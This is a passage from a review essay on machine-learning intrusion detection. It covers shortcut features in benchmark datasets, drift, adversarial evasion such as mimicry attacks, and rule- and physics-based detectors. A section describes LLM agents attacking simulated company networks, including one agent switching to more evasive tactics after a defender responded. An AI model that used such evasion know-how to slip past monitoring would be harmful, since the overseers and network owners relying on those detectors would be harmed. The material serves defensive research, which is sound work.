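The researchers suspected that exact port numbers would let a model recognise which dataset a packet came from without learning anything about attacks. They therefore replaced each number with one of four categories: no port, well-known (below 1024), registered (1024 to 49151) and dynamic (49152 and above). They then estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions of the decision tree and the MLP. In both models, the five most important inputs were all port categories, which accounted for 83% of the total importance in the tree and 73% in the MLP.

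The tree relied most on whether the destination port was missing. In the training data, 40.5% of attack packets had no destination port, compared with 0.42% of attack records in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. Hakim, Uddin and Anich argue that this reliance is enough to explain the collapse.

I think this claims too much for the evidence, at least on WUSTL.

The tree caught 98% of the attacks on WUSTL but failed by flagging benign traffic, which a missing warning sign would not explain. To explain it, we would need to know which port categories the benign traffic fell into, and the paper doesn't report this. It also gives no cross-network scores for models that used exact port numbers, so we can't tell whether the coarser categories helped. The paper describes another 2026 experiment, in which Bilal and colleagues removed addresses and ports altogether, and F1 still fell by up to 30 percentage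 points between industrial datasets.

### What a few local examples repaired

The obvious remedy is to update the detector with some labeled examples from its new network. Hakim, Uddin and Anich tried this on Gotham, updating the detector on half of a sample and testing it on the other half.

With 2,961 local examples, the LSTM's F1 rose to 0.585, but with 14,805 it fell to 0.429. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 examples, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The MLP barely improved, and the 1D-CNN did not improve. The comparison slightly favours the tree because the researchers rebuilt it from both the old and new data but updated the neural networks on the new data only.

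Even the best result is far below the 0.97 that the models reached on the network they were trained on, and it required 14,805 labeled examples. If attacks were as common as they are in Gotham, about 1,500 of those examples would be attacks. Few factories have recorded that many attacks on their own network, let alone labeled them.

### Other pairs of networks

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of three standard models on UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. A random forest trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 was 95.1% accurate, and one trained and tested on TON_IoT was 99.8% accurate. When the model was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, accuracy fell to 38.1% in one direction and 39.5% in the other. The published scores imply that in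 both directions it flagged a larger share of benign flows than of attacks.

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, in effect labeled every record an attack when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT. It scored 77.8%, so it looked as if it had transferred well, but about 78% of the TON_IoT records are attacks, and a program that always raised an alert would have done equally well.

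This experiment has a flaw that the industrial one avoids. The models used every available measurement when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but only the seven shared measurements when tested on a different one. Some of the drop may come from the lost measurements, and we can't say how much without also testing the models on their original dataset with only those seven.

Earlier studies found similar failures. Hakim, Uddin and Anich describe a 2024 study in which Cantone, Marrocco and Bria trained four classifiers on one enterprise dataset. The classifiers scored almost perfectly on that dataset but only at chance level on three others. Cantone and colleagues attributed the drop to peculiarities of the datasets rather than to any single feature. In 2022, Verkerken and colleagues reported that detectors trained without attack labels also perform much worse on another dataset.

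*The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) is more hopeful about mixing data from several networks. It argues that normal traffic differs from network to network, but that an attack behaves in much the same way on any of them. For example, an infected machine contacts its controller periodically whatever else the network is doing. A company with no recorded attacks could therefore combine its own benign traffic with attacks from elsewhere. The paper's framework, XeNIDS, does this with flow records. In a demonstration on six datasets, adding other networks' attacks to the training data greatly improved detection of those attacks.

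If all the benign flows come from one network and some of the attacks come from another, a detector can score well by learning to tell the networks apart. This is easier when different tools generated the flow records, and Apruzzese and colleagues warn that inconsistent formats can produce unreliable detectors.

The premise that attacks are the same everywhere is also doubtful in practice, because datasets use the same name for different attacks. *DI-NIDS* (2022), for example, treats denial of service in UNSW-NB15 and in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as completely different types of attack. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the label includes Slowloris, which ties up a server with unfinished requests. A test across datasets therefore usually changes the attack variants along with the network, and either could cause a low detection rate. False alerts on benign traffic are clearer evidence that a detector has trouble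 with the new network, so the benign columns in the table are especially important.

### One shortcut, from training to failure

A shortcut feature is a measurement that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to how the attack works. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports many of these in seven popular datasets.

When two machines open a TCP connection, each sends the other an initial window size, which is the amount of data it is ready to receive. This number depends largely on the operating system and its settings. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 includes attacks with Hulk, a tool that floods a web server with requests. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise Hulk from the initial window size alone, and its F1 was nearly perfect. Flooding a server doesn't require a particular window size, so the most likely explanation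 is that the attacking machines in the testbed happened to use a value that was rare in the benign traffic.

CIC-IDS2017 also contains Hulk attacks and records window size, but the forest classified none of its Hulk flows correctly. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers retrained the forest on the 2017 data. If they did not, a rule that was nearly perfect on one network detected no Hulk flows on another. If they did, window size did not help identify Hulk in the 2017 data. Either way, the link between window size and Hulk was an accident of the 2018 testbed.

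### Why benchmark scores did not reveal the problem

Researchers commonly shuffle a dataset, train on, for example, three quarters of it, and test on the rest. Near-identical flows from one attack then end up in both parts, as they did in Zaro's test on known attacks, so any shortcut the detector learned works as well in the test as in training. Shuffling also lets the detector train on Friday afternoon's traffic before it is tested on Friday morning's.

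This is a serious problem because the attacks in these datasets vary so little. In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack targeted the same default web page. Flood and colleagues found that, as a result, 97% of the values for the size of the server's replies were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that did not occur in the benign traffic. They compared LUCID, a well-known neural network that takes 100 numbers per flow, with a random forest that took only three numbers per flow. Both were 99.7% accurate. LUCID might still be better on varied traffic, but researchers can't test that with this dataset.

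In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced other problems in CIC-IDS2017 to the program that turned packets into flows. A TCP connection normally closes once each side has sent a packet with a FIN flag to show that it has finished sending. But the program ended the flow at the first FIN and counted the leftover packets as a new flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The random forest learned to recognise them by features such as header length, which reflected quirks of the attack tools unrelated to the attacks.

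The labels were wrong as well. The dataset's creators labeled flows by address and time, so any connection between attacker and victim during an attack counted as malicious, even if it carried no data. Two thirds of the infected machines' attempts to reach the botnet's controller had failed. The random forest had learned to recognize the reset packets that mark a refused connection, so it detected failed connections instead of botnet traffic.

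Correcting these errors raised the forest's F1 on botnet traffic from 0.60 to 0.99, while its overall accuracy stayed at 0.99. Errors in a dataset can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is, and an overall score may not show the difference. The corrected flows still come from the same few attack sessions, so the higher F1 is not evidence that the detector would work on another network.

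*NetSentry* (2022) describes a stricter test. Its detector was trained on the earlier 70% of the traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, tested on the later 30%, and then tested on CIC-IDS2017, a separate dataset not used in training.

### Decay over time, drift alarms and retraining

Even if a detector stays on the network it was trained on, that network can change until it no longer resembles the training data. Goldschmidt and Chudá call the resulting gradual loss of performance model drift and consider it a major obstacle to using learned detectors in practice. The benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring it. CIC-IDS2017 covers enough time to show the early rise in false alerts that Zaro found, but not what happens after a year.

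A drift alarm is meant to warn the owner that the detector is going out of date. The simplest kind compares recent traffic with the training data and needs no labels. Even the daily number of alerts can serve as a drift alarm. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raises about 10,000 false alerts and 76 true ones a day. If new software raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, the total rises by about 5,000. But if attackers switch to a method the detector misses entirely, the total falls by only 76. This kind of alarm is therefore far more sensitive to changes in ordinary traffic than to changes in attacks.

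More elaborate drift detectors look for individual flows that fit no known class. One of these, CADE, achieved an F1 of 0.87 on SSH password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and above 0.99 on both Hulk and infiltration. Its creators had left each of these attacks out of training in turn. But CADE's input included timestamps, and each attack in that dataset took place within a short period. When Flood and colleagues removed the timestamps, the scores fell to 0.12, 0.76 and 0.05, respectively. On a corrected version of the dataset, removing the timestamps lowered the password guessing score from 0.50 to zero but left the other two above 0.99.

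Once an alarm has gone off, the owner can retrain the detector. This works best for benign changes, because the new backup program produces plenty of examples and the detector should stop flagging it after retraining. Attacks are harder because somebody has to find and label them first. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an estimate that a company can label 80 malware samples a day. If network flows took as long, labeling the 14,805 examples that restored the decision tree's performance would take about six months, and the network might have changed again by then.

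Active learning reduces this work by choosing which flows an analyst should label. Many such methods choose the flows on which the detector is least certain, so an attack that the detector confidently calls benign never reaches the analyst. Retraining on all recent unlabeled traffic as if it were benign is riskier still, because if an intruder is already on the network, the detector will learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

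## Attackers who change their behaviour to avoid a detector

An intruder can change an attack specifically to get past the detector, whereas the differences between networks in the last section were unrelated to it.

### Mimicry

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied detectors that monitor a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or sending data. They tested a detector called pH. During training, pH records the runs of six consecutive calls that a program makes in ordinary use. After that, it counts any run it did not record as a mismatch, and if mismatches accumulate, it slows the program down and raises an alarm.

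A hijacked program usually makes sequences of system calls that it never made before, but an attacker can hide them by inserting extra calls as padding. For example, a simpler detector might check only pairs of calls, for a program whose normal pairs are open–read, read–write and write–close. An attack that opens a file and immediately writes to it produces the pair open–write, which raises an alert. If the attacker inserts an unneeded read between the two calls, the pairs become open–read and read–write, which are both normal, and the attack still changes the file. Wagner and Soto found that almost any system call can serve as padding, because a call that fails does nothing, and no detector they knew of checked whether calls had succeeded.

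They called this a mimicry attack. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alert, and let M be the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when some sequence belongs to both:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

For a detector like pH, a computer can check this by exhaustive search, which took less than a second in their tests.

Wagner and Soto started from a published attack on a file-transfer server. pH detected this attack, and their first search found no overlap between A and M, because three of the attack's calls could not occur without a mismatch. They then asked what the attacker needed, and found that a slightly different attack could do similar harm without those three calls. When they redefined M accordingly, the search found a sequence that caused no mismatches. The process took a few hours. If they had stopped after the first search, pH would have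 looked secure, but only because they had defined the attacker's goal too narrowly.

They used a separate program to confirm that the finished attack's sequence matched the collection of normal runs, but did not run the attack on a machine protected by pH. They tested only one attack on one server, and said that this established a risk but not its size.

### The attacker moves second

The same reasoning applies to a learned detector that gives each input an alert score. Let z be an attack, C(z) the set of altered versions that still work, s the detector's scoring function and t its threshold. The defender chooses s and t. The attacker then chooses the working version with the lowest score,

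z* = argmin s(z′) over all z′ in C(z),

and evades detection if s(z*) < t. A defender who expects this should therefore choose the detector that catches the most attacks after the attacker has replied, while keeping false alerts within an acceptable limit:

maximise the share of attacks for which min s(z′) ≥ t, with a false-positive rate of at most, say, 1%

Ordinary tests don't measure a detector's worst case. Suppose an attack has 1,000 working versions and the detector catches 990 of them. The detection rate is 99% if the versions turn up at random, but zero if the attacker can find one of the other ten and use it every time. Evasion differs from other kinds of distribution shift because the attacker selects the change for its effect on the detection rate.

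Zaro's experiments show how much the selection matters. In the results described earlier, a typical measurement could roughly double. Zaro also ran a stress test in which it could change about fivefold, which few real attackers could manage. The table gives the share of known attacks that the detectors still caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| How the changes were chosen | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
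|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| By attacking a different neural network | 100% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| Using the detector's internal workings | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| By trial and error, using only its scores | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

Random changes barely affected the 1D-CNN, but changes of the same size chosen by a directed search got most attacks past it. The trial-and-error search was at least as effective as the search that used the network's internals, although it used a smaller sample of flows, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

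A detector can also appear secure because the test searched poorly for attacks that evade it. Many searches follow the direction in which the detector's score falls fastest. This fails on decision trees, because their scores change in steps and a small change to the input usually has no effect. A researcher who tried only this kind of search could wrongly conclude that the trees were secure. Testers should therefore design attacks around how the defence works, which researchers call adaptive testing.

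Zaro did this for the two tree-based detectors by formulating the search as an exact mathematical problem. For at least 98.8% of the sampled attack flows with the random forest and 99.3% with XGBoost, the solver proved that no permitted change, even at the larger size, would bring the score below the threshold. This is much stronger evidence than a failed search. The trees did better than expected. Zaro suggests that they may rely on measurements the attacker was not allowed to change, but did not test this.

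Attackers may be able to evade a detector even if defenders keep its details secret. Wagner and Soto expected the code of any popular detector to leak, and thought an attacker could estimate what counts as normal by running the same software on another machine. Attackers may not even need the same model. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports that changes designed to fool one model often fooled others that used the same learning technique, even when the models shared no training data. The average success rate was 73% for one attack method and 97% for another. Changes transferred much less well in Zaro's experiment, so secrecy may give some protection, but defenders shouldn't rely on it.

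### Feature vectors and real traffic

Zaro's searches changed numbers in a table, but an intruder has to send packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model takes as input, and the problem space, which contains the real things those numbers describe, such as programs or network connections.

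A program φ turns a real connection z into its flow record x = φ(z). A search in feature space finds a change δ that makes x + δ look benign. To use it, the attacker needs a real connection whose record is x + δ, and there may not be one.

Consider a connection in which an attacker guesses passwords.

| Measurement | What determines it | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the packets sent to the server | The attacker's software | Add padding where the protocol allows it, but not send less than a guess requires |
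| Gaps between those packets | The attacker's software | Wait longer, and make fewer guesses |
| Size of the server's replies | The victim's software | Influence it only indirectly |
| Flags that open the connection | The TCP specification | Almost nothing, because the connection needs its handshake |
| Bytes per second | Total bytes divided by duration | Change it only by changing the bytes or the duration |

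If a connection carries 3,000 bytes in two seconds, its rate is 1,500 bytes per second. A search in feature space might double the duration but leave the byte count and rate unchanged, which gives a record that no connection could produce.

Real changes also have side effects. If the attacker sends more data, the server will usually send more acknowledgements, which also changes the counts for traffic from the server. The real connection's record is therefore x + δ + η, where η is the change caused by these side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that η can make the attack look more benign or more suspicious, and that attackers often can't predict which.

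They list four things that anyone designing such an attack should specify: the changes the attacker can make, the behaviour those changes must preserve, how the result will look to a person who inspects it, and which automatic cleaning steps it must withstand. For example, software that strips unused code from a program before analysis would undo an evasion that depended on adding such code.

They also prove that a real evasion can exist only if feature space contains an evasion that obeys the same constraints. Finding an evasion in feature space therefore shows only that a real one may exist, but an exhaustive search that finds none rules out real evasions too. Zaro's exact result for the trees rules out real evasions in this way, provided the constraints are right.

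The trees may be easier to defeat than the proof suggests, for two reasons. Zaro limited the size of each change, but a patient intruder can slow an attack down a thousandfold. Zaro also treated the initial window size as fixed, although attackers can change it on their own machines. If the trees rely on window size, as the forest that Flood and colleagues trained to recognise Hulk did, an intruder could evade them by changing it.

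### Evasions that could not happen

Constraints can rule out impossible test attacks. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how many generated evasions would pass such a check. They trained a plain neural network (an MLP) to separate attacks from benign connections in NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of simulated traffic. They then altered the attack records with seven standard methods to make the network misclassify them.

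Their filter discarded any record that broke basic rules. A connection must use exactly one protocol, a yes-or-no field must contain 0 or 1, and the service and connection status must be possible for the protocol. Up to 80.3% of the altered records failed, depending on the method. When they generated the evasions against a convolutional network instead, four of the methods produced no valid records.

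Grini and colleagues also tried the evasions designed for the MLP on seven other models, before and after filtering. They report severity, which appears to be the percentage of attacks that get past the model. For PGD, a method that tends to change every number in a record, severity fell from 48.0 to 4.3 on a random forest and from 54.4 to 0.2 on a convolutional network. For JSMA, which changes only a few numbers, severity fell less on some models. It rose from 35.4 to 44.1 on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each record according to the most similar training examples. That was the only increase in the table, so it is hard to see why they conclude that constraints often make evasions more damaging.

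The paper concludes that earlier tests may have greatly exaggerated how vulnerable detectors are. This is a fair criticism of tests that count impossible records as successes, but it does not show that the detectors are secure, because the attack methods in this experiment ignored the rules while searching and the filter then discarded the records that broke them. A competent attacker would search only among changes that obey the rules.

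Two other experiments suggest that this makes a big difference. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, a version of JSMA that took the constraints into account succeeded on every attempt for most of the inputs it tried. Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered flows were arithmetically inconsistent, similar to the worst rate that Grini and colleagues found. But Zaro repaired the flows during the search instead of discarding them afterwards. The 1D-CNN then caught only 20.7% of the trial-and-error attacks at the larger size of change, compared with 18.7% before the repairs.

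The published filter also does not check whether byte counts agree with durations or whether the attacker could have changed the altered fields. Some of the records that pass may therefore be impossible too, and even a record with no contradictions might not correspond to a working attack.

### What the constraints tell the defender

Defenders can also use an attacker's constraints to work out which measurements are hard to fake. An attacker can pad packets with almost no effort, so a detector that relies on packet size is easy to evade. Slowing down hinders the attacker more. At ten password guesses a second, 10,000 guesses take 17 minutes, but at one a minute they take a week. A detector that forces attackers to slow down this much is useful even if it never raises an alert.

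Wagner and Soto drew similar lessons for system calls. They recommended checking which calls fail and what each call acts on, since opening a music file is very different from opening the password file. They also recommended keeping the collection of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Each step shrinks A, the set of sequences that raise no alert, so the attacker has fewer sequences to choose from.

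However, a measurement can be hard to change and still be useless. In CIC-IDS2017, the size of the server's replies revealed denial-of-service attacks only because they all requested the same page, and a real attacker could request another. Defenders need measurements that are both hard to change and tied to something the attack has to do.

### Training on altered attacks

Adversarial training builds the attacker's reply into the learning process. For each training example, the program first searches for the permitted change that makes the model's answer most wrong, then adjusts the model to get the altered example right:

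choose weights w to minimise the average of max loss(w, x + δ) over all permitted changes δ

The model becomes harder to evade with the kinds of change it trained on, but training takes more computing time. If each search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as many passes through the network. Accuracy on ordinary inputs often falls too. In image recognition, where researchers have studied the method most, models trained this way usually misclassify more unaltered pictures. In an intrusion detector, this could mean more false alerts.

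If the permitted changes include impossible records, the model may lose accuracy in order to resist attacks that nobody could carry out. The training also offers no assurance against anything an intruder can do that the permitted changes leave out. The held-out tests showed that resistance to altered copies of known attacks does not reliably carry over to a new attack family.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested another way of hardening a model, and their results show that it can reduce detection and that its benefit can be mismeasured. They used about 170,000 Android apps and two malware detectors. DREBIN adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests. Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN, spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features to evade it. Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Each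 detector used its own threshold, so a difference in false-positive rates may account for part of this gap.

The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and automatically added code from harmless apps to the malicious ones. The added code never ran, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same. Except for apps on which their software crashed, they produced a working evasion for every malicious app that either detector had caught, usually in less than two minutes.

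Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, which its designers counted as extra effort. But copying in one piece of code can change many features at once, so Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting altered features had overstated the protection Sec-SVM gave.

### Attacks run by AI agents

An attacker's search takes skill and time, and AI agents could reduce the need for both. In several experiments in 2026, agents based on large language models attacked simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges.

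The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps in which the agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the task would take people 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten a month later. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

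These ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model also had no reason to avoid detection, and nobody knows how many alerts it would have caused.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on several networks, first alone and then against AI agents that repaired weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded to them. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when it was alone and none against the best arrangement of defenders. On a simulated military network, it went from taking over all 16 machines to none. On a company network, it took over 45% fewer machines when defenders were present and progressed a third as fast.

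The study measures success by targets and machines captured, not by detection and false-positive rates. Because the defenders also repaired weaknesses, an attack could fail without being detected. An attack could also succeed after being detected. On the company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times sooner than the leading model did, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

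The military result may also be weaker than it looks. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) reports that most of the earlier attack sessions on the same military network achieved only partial compromise, even with nobody defending it, so one failure against a defender doesn't show much. The researchers also work for the companies that make the agents and some of the ranges, so independent replication would help.

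*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) gives more attention to false alerts. It compares automated defenders with human operators against two attacker profiles, with and without ordinary activity from simulated users. The automated defender that best limited the damage from attacks also had the highest defence costs, while the human operators were best at avoiding false alerts. A defender that responds to everything can stop many attacks, but its responses would also disrupt the company.

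None of these experiments measured how often a learned detector catches an AI agent that is trying to avoid it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which an attacking agent switched to more evasive tactics after a defending agent responded to its first plan. The two agents only proposed plans for a simulated system, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the new tactics would work. AISI plans to test models on ranges with active defences, where an agent would have a reason to keep its alert score low.

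## Detectors built on rules for how a system should behave

Wagner and Soto advised defenders to keep their description of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. The detectors in the last three sections learned from recorded activity, but in specification-based detection, people write the description. They state what a program, protocol or machine may do, and the detector raises an alert when it does anything else. Uppuluri and Sekar (2001), in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, described this as a promising way to combine the accuracy of signatures on known attacks with the ability of anomaly detectors to catch novel ones.

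The method needs no examples of attacks. An anomaly detector would flag the office computer's new backup program because its behaviour is unusual, even though it is harmless. A detector that checks only the TCP specification would not flag the program, because it obeys the specification. For the same reason, that detector would miss a thief who copies the customer database over TCP.

### Counting the steps of a protocol

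*Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) combined written specifications with learned statistics. It described each protocol as a state machine, which lists the states a connection can be in and the events that move it between states.

Their simplest machine describes a gateway between an organisation's network and the internet. When a packet arrives for an internal computer, the machine moves from its starting state to "packet received". When the gateway passes the packet on, the machine moves to "done". If the gateway hasn't passed it on within 60 seconds, the machine takes a different transition to "done", called a timeout. The detector starts a new copy of the machine for each arriving packet and deletes the copy when it finishes.

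Timeouts happen on healthy networks, for example when the gateway can't find the computer a packet is addressed to, so one timeout does not raise an alert. The written part of the system determines what the detector counts, which is how often the copies take each transition. The detector then learns from a training period which counts are normal.

This lets the detector catch an IP sweep without being given a description of one. In a sweep, an attacker sends packets to many addresses to find out which are in use. Many of the addresses don't exist, so timeouts suddenly become frequent.

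### A handshake that nobody finishes

The machine for TCP has more than forty transitions. To open a connection, a client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client completes the handshake with an ACK. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends many SYN packets, usually from false addresses, and never sends the final ACK. The server has to store each half-open connection, and once it reaches its limit, it refuses new connections from real users.

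Each of these connections is allowed on its own, because clients do sometimes stop responding and the machine has a timeout for this. The attack can be detected only from the number of timeouts.

Suppose that during training a server never had more than three such timeouts in any ten seconds. The detector sorts counts into bins that grow geometrically, such as 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15. It raises an alert when a count lands more than one bin above the highest bin it saw in training. The highest here was 2–3, so the detector raises an alert at eight timeouts in ten seconds. A flood of 500 unfinished handshakes far exceeds that threshold.

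The detector counts timeouts over seven periods, from a thousandth of a second to a thousand seconds. An attacker who kept to seven timeouts every ten seconds would still cause 700 in a thousand seconds. If the most in training was 60, the detector would raise an alert above 127. An attacker who spread 127 handshakes evenly over a thousand seconds, against a server that drops unfinished ones after a minute, would hold only about eight open at once, which is unlikely to bother any server.

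False source addresses don't help the attacker much either, because the detector keeps separate counts for each source, each server and various combinations. An attacker who changes the source address quickly can keep the count for each source low, but the counts for the server still rise.

### Results on the 1999 DARPA data

Sekar and colleagues tested the detector on recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 1999 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The recordings imitate a large organisation's traffic and include staged attacks. The detector caught all 43 attacks that the researchers considered within its scope, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. Some of the port scans it caught consisted of three packets, each from a different machine.

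However, the researchers had written machines only for IP and TCP, so they tested only scans and denial-of-service attacks. They also excluded six types of attack that need only one harmful packet, because the detector looks for repetition. One of these, called Land, is a single SYN packet with the same source and destination. The perfect score therefore applies only to scans and denial-of-service attacks that involve repetition, and doesn't measure how well the detector would catch the use of stolen passwords or quiet theft of data.

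The researchers merged alerts that came within a few minutes of each other, so the figure of 5.5 false alarms a day counts merged alarms rather than individual alerts. Over two weeks of test data, that makes 55 to 77 false alarms, depending on whether the recordings included weekends. If each attack produced one merged alarm, around four in ten alarms were real. The proportion would be much lower on most networks, which suffer far fewer attacks. Still, an analyst can look into five or six alarms a day, but not the 10,000 in the earlier base-rate example.

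The statistics were learned without these attacks, and the protocol rules do not describe attacks. But the attacks in this dataset were public by 2002, so the researchers could have chosen their measurements with them in mind. They tried to avoid this by counting every transition instead of picking the useful ones. They also acknowledged doubts about how realistic the data were.

A second test used a state machine for email on a network with 400 simulated users. The detector caught the virus in all seven runs where other defences had failed to contain it, and it raised no false alarms. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had tuned the detector to wait until a virus was out of control.

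### Rules that come from physics

In an industrial control system, computers operate equipment such as pumps and valves. Physical law limits what that equipment can do, even when an intruder controls it.

Take a water tank with straight sides. Water that flows in and does not flow out must raise the level:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank's base

Suppose the base is 2 square metres, 3 litres a second flow in, and 1 litre a second flows out. In ten seconds the tank gains 20 litres, so the level should rise by 10 millimetres. Sensors are never exact, so the detector allows some error, say 2 millimetres, and raises an alert if

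|measured change − predicted change| > 2 mm

Now suppose an intruder wants the tank to overflow and falsifies the level reading so that it drops by 1 millimetre a second. Because the reading is falling, the controller keeps filling the tank. After ten seconds the reading has fallen by 10 millimetres when it should have risen by 10, and the 20-millimetre discrepancy raises an alert.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows this rule catching a very similar attack in recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. The paper also uses a second kind of rule, under which a running pump should move about its usual amount of water through the pipe and a stopped pump should move none. In another recorded attack, someone switched a pump off, and a standby pump kept the water flowing. This broke the rule because the flow meter still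 measured flow while the first pump's signal was "off".

### From 22 rules to four million

Engineers can write such rules from a plant's design drawings, but a plant may have a hundred sensors and actuators (pumps, valves and other moving parts). In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) derived 22 rules from the drawings of WADI, a water distribution testbed with 67 sensors and 36 actuators, with help from its operators.

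The paper describes writing rules by hand as costly and error-prone, and it seems to contain such an error itself. The text says the valve feeding a tank should be open when the water level is low, but the printed rule has it open when the level is high. A detector using the printed rule would raise an alarm whenever the valve correctly closed on a full tank.

Feng and colleagues therefore wrote a program to find rules in logs of normal operation. The program turns each second of the log into statements such as "pump 1 is on" or "the level in tank 2 is below the point where the valve opens". It finds the useful sensor values by grouping the ways each reading changes and looking for the readings at which pumps and valves switch. It then searches for rules of the form "whenever X is true, Y is true" that have no exceptions in the log, and discards patterns that occur too rarely because they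 could be coincidences.

The researchers mined 3,259 rules from twelve days of logs, even though they allowed no more than one second in 10,000 to break a rule during two further days without attacks. That limit allows about nine false alerts a day if each such second raises one. They then tested the rules on two days containing 15 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the logs. They report that the mined rules clearly outperformed both the 22 hand-written rules and a neural network that predicted sensor readings.

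A mined rule is weaker knowledge than a law of physics because it describes only what always happened during those twelve days. If the operators run two pumps together for the first time on day thirteen, they may break a mined rule even though nothing is wrong. Mining rules saves labour, but the resulting detector can raise false alarms on new benign behaviour, as an anomaly detector does.

Mining rules from data can also produce more rules than anyone could check. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports 4,502,209 rules from seven days of normal operation at SWaT, using a setting that accepted patterns found in as few as one of 410,400 records. At ten seconds per rule, an engineer would need more than six working years to read them all.

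### How many attacks break a physical rule?

Nijsse and colleagues fixed the form of the rules in advance, allowing only tank balances and links between actuators and flows. A program then learned which of these rules held at a plant and with what numerical values. Their main aim was to check the data that several plants contribute to a shared detector, but they also checked which recorded attacks would break the rules. The data used to find the rules contained none of these attacks.

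Five rules caught 12 of the 35 attacks on SWaT, and nine rules caught 20. An attack counted as caught if more than 1% of its records broke a rule. None of 25 stretches of normal operation from three water systems crossed that threshold. In the worst stretch, 0.51% of records broke a rule, so a live detector that reacted to single records would have raised about 24 false alerts in six and a half hours.

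So even the larger set missed 15 of the 35 attacks. This fits an earlier audit by Cho and colleagues, which Nijsse and colleagues describe, in which mined rules flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks on the same plant. Rules can't catch an attack on a part of the plant that has no meters, or one that changes readings by less than their normal noise.

How well the approach works also depends on the plant. At WADI, the program found no usable tank balances, only seven links between actuators and flows. At HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found no links and three weak balances, which failed to flag any batch of fabricated data.

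### Readable rules for floods in industrial networks

A detector published in August 2026 uses rules in a different way. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, built it to spot denial-of-service attacks at the boundary between a plant's network and the company's office network. A small neural network scores the last 16 flow records, a decision tree scores the newest one, and the system combines them:

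combined score = a × network score + (1 − a) × tree score

The paper calls the tree symbolic because each of its decisions is a chain of at most five readable tests. But the tree learned those tests from labelled traffic and, as the paper states, contains no prior knowledge. It is therefore not a specification, and its success would not show that written knowledge helps with new attacks.

The researchers tested the detector on CIC-DDoS2019, a public dataset of flood attacks. In one test, the attack types also appeared in the training data. In the other, they held out a whole day of traffic, and 89% of its attack records belonged to types absent from the training day.

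| Detector | Familiar types: attacks missed | Familiar types: benign flagged | Mostly new types: attacks missed | Mostly new types: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.26% | 0.51% | 0.02% | 45.3% |
| Decision tree | 0.17% | 0.87% | 3.13% | 0.40% |
| Combined | 0.08% | 0.79% | 3.13% | 0.40% |

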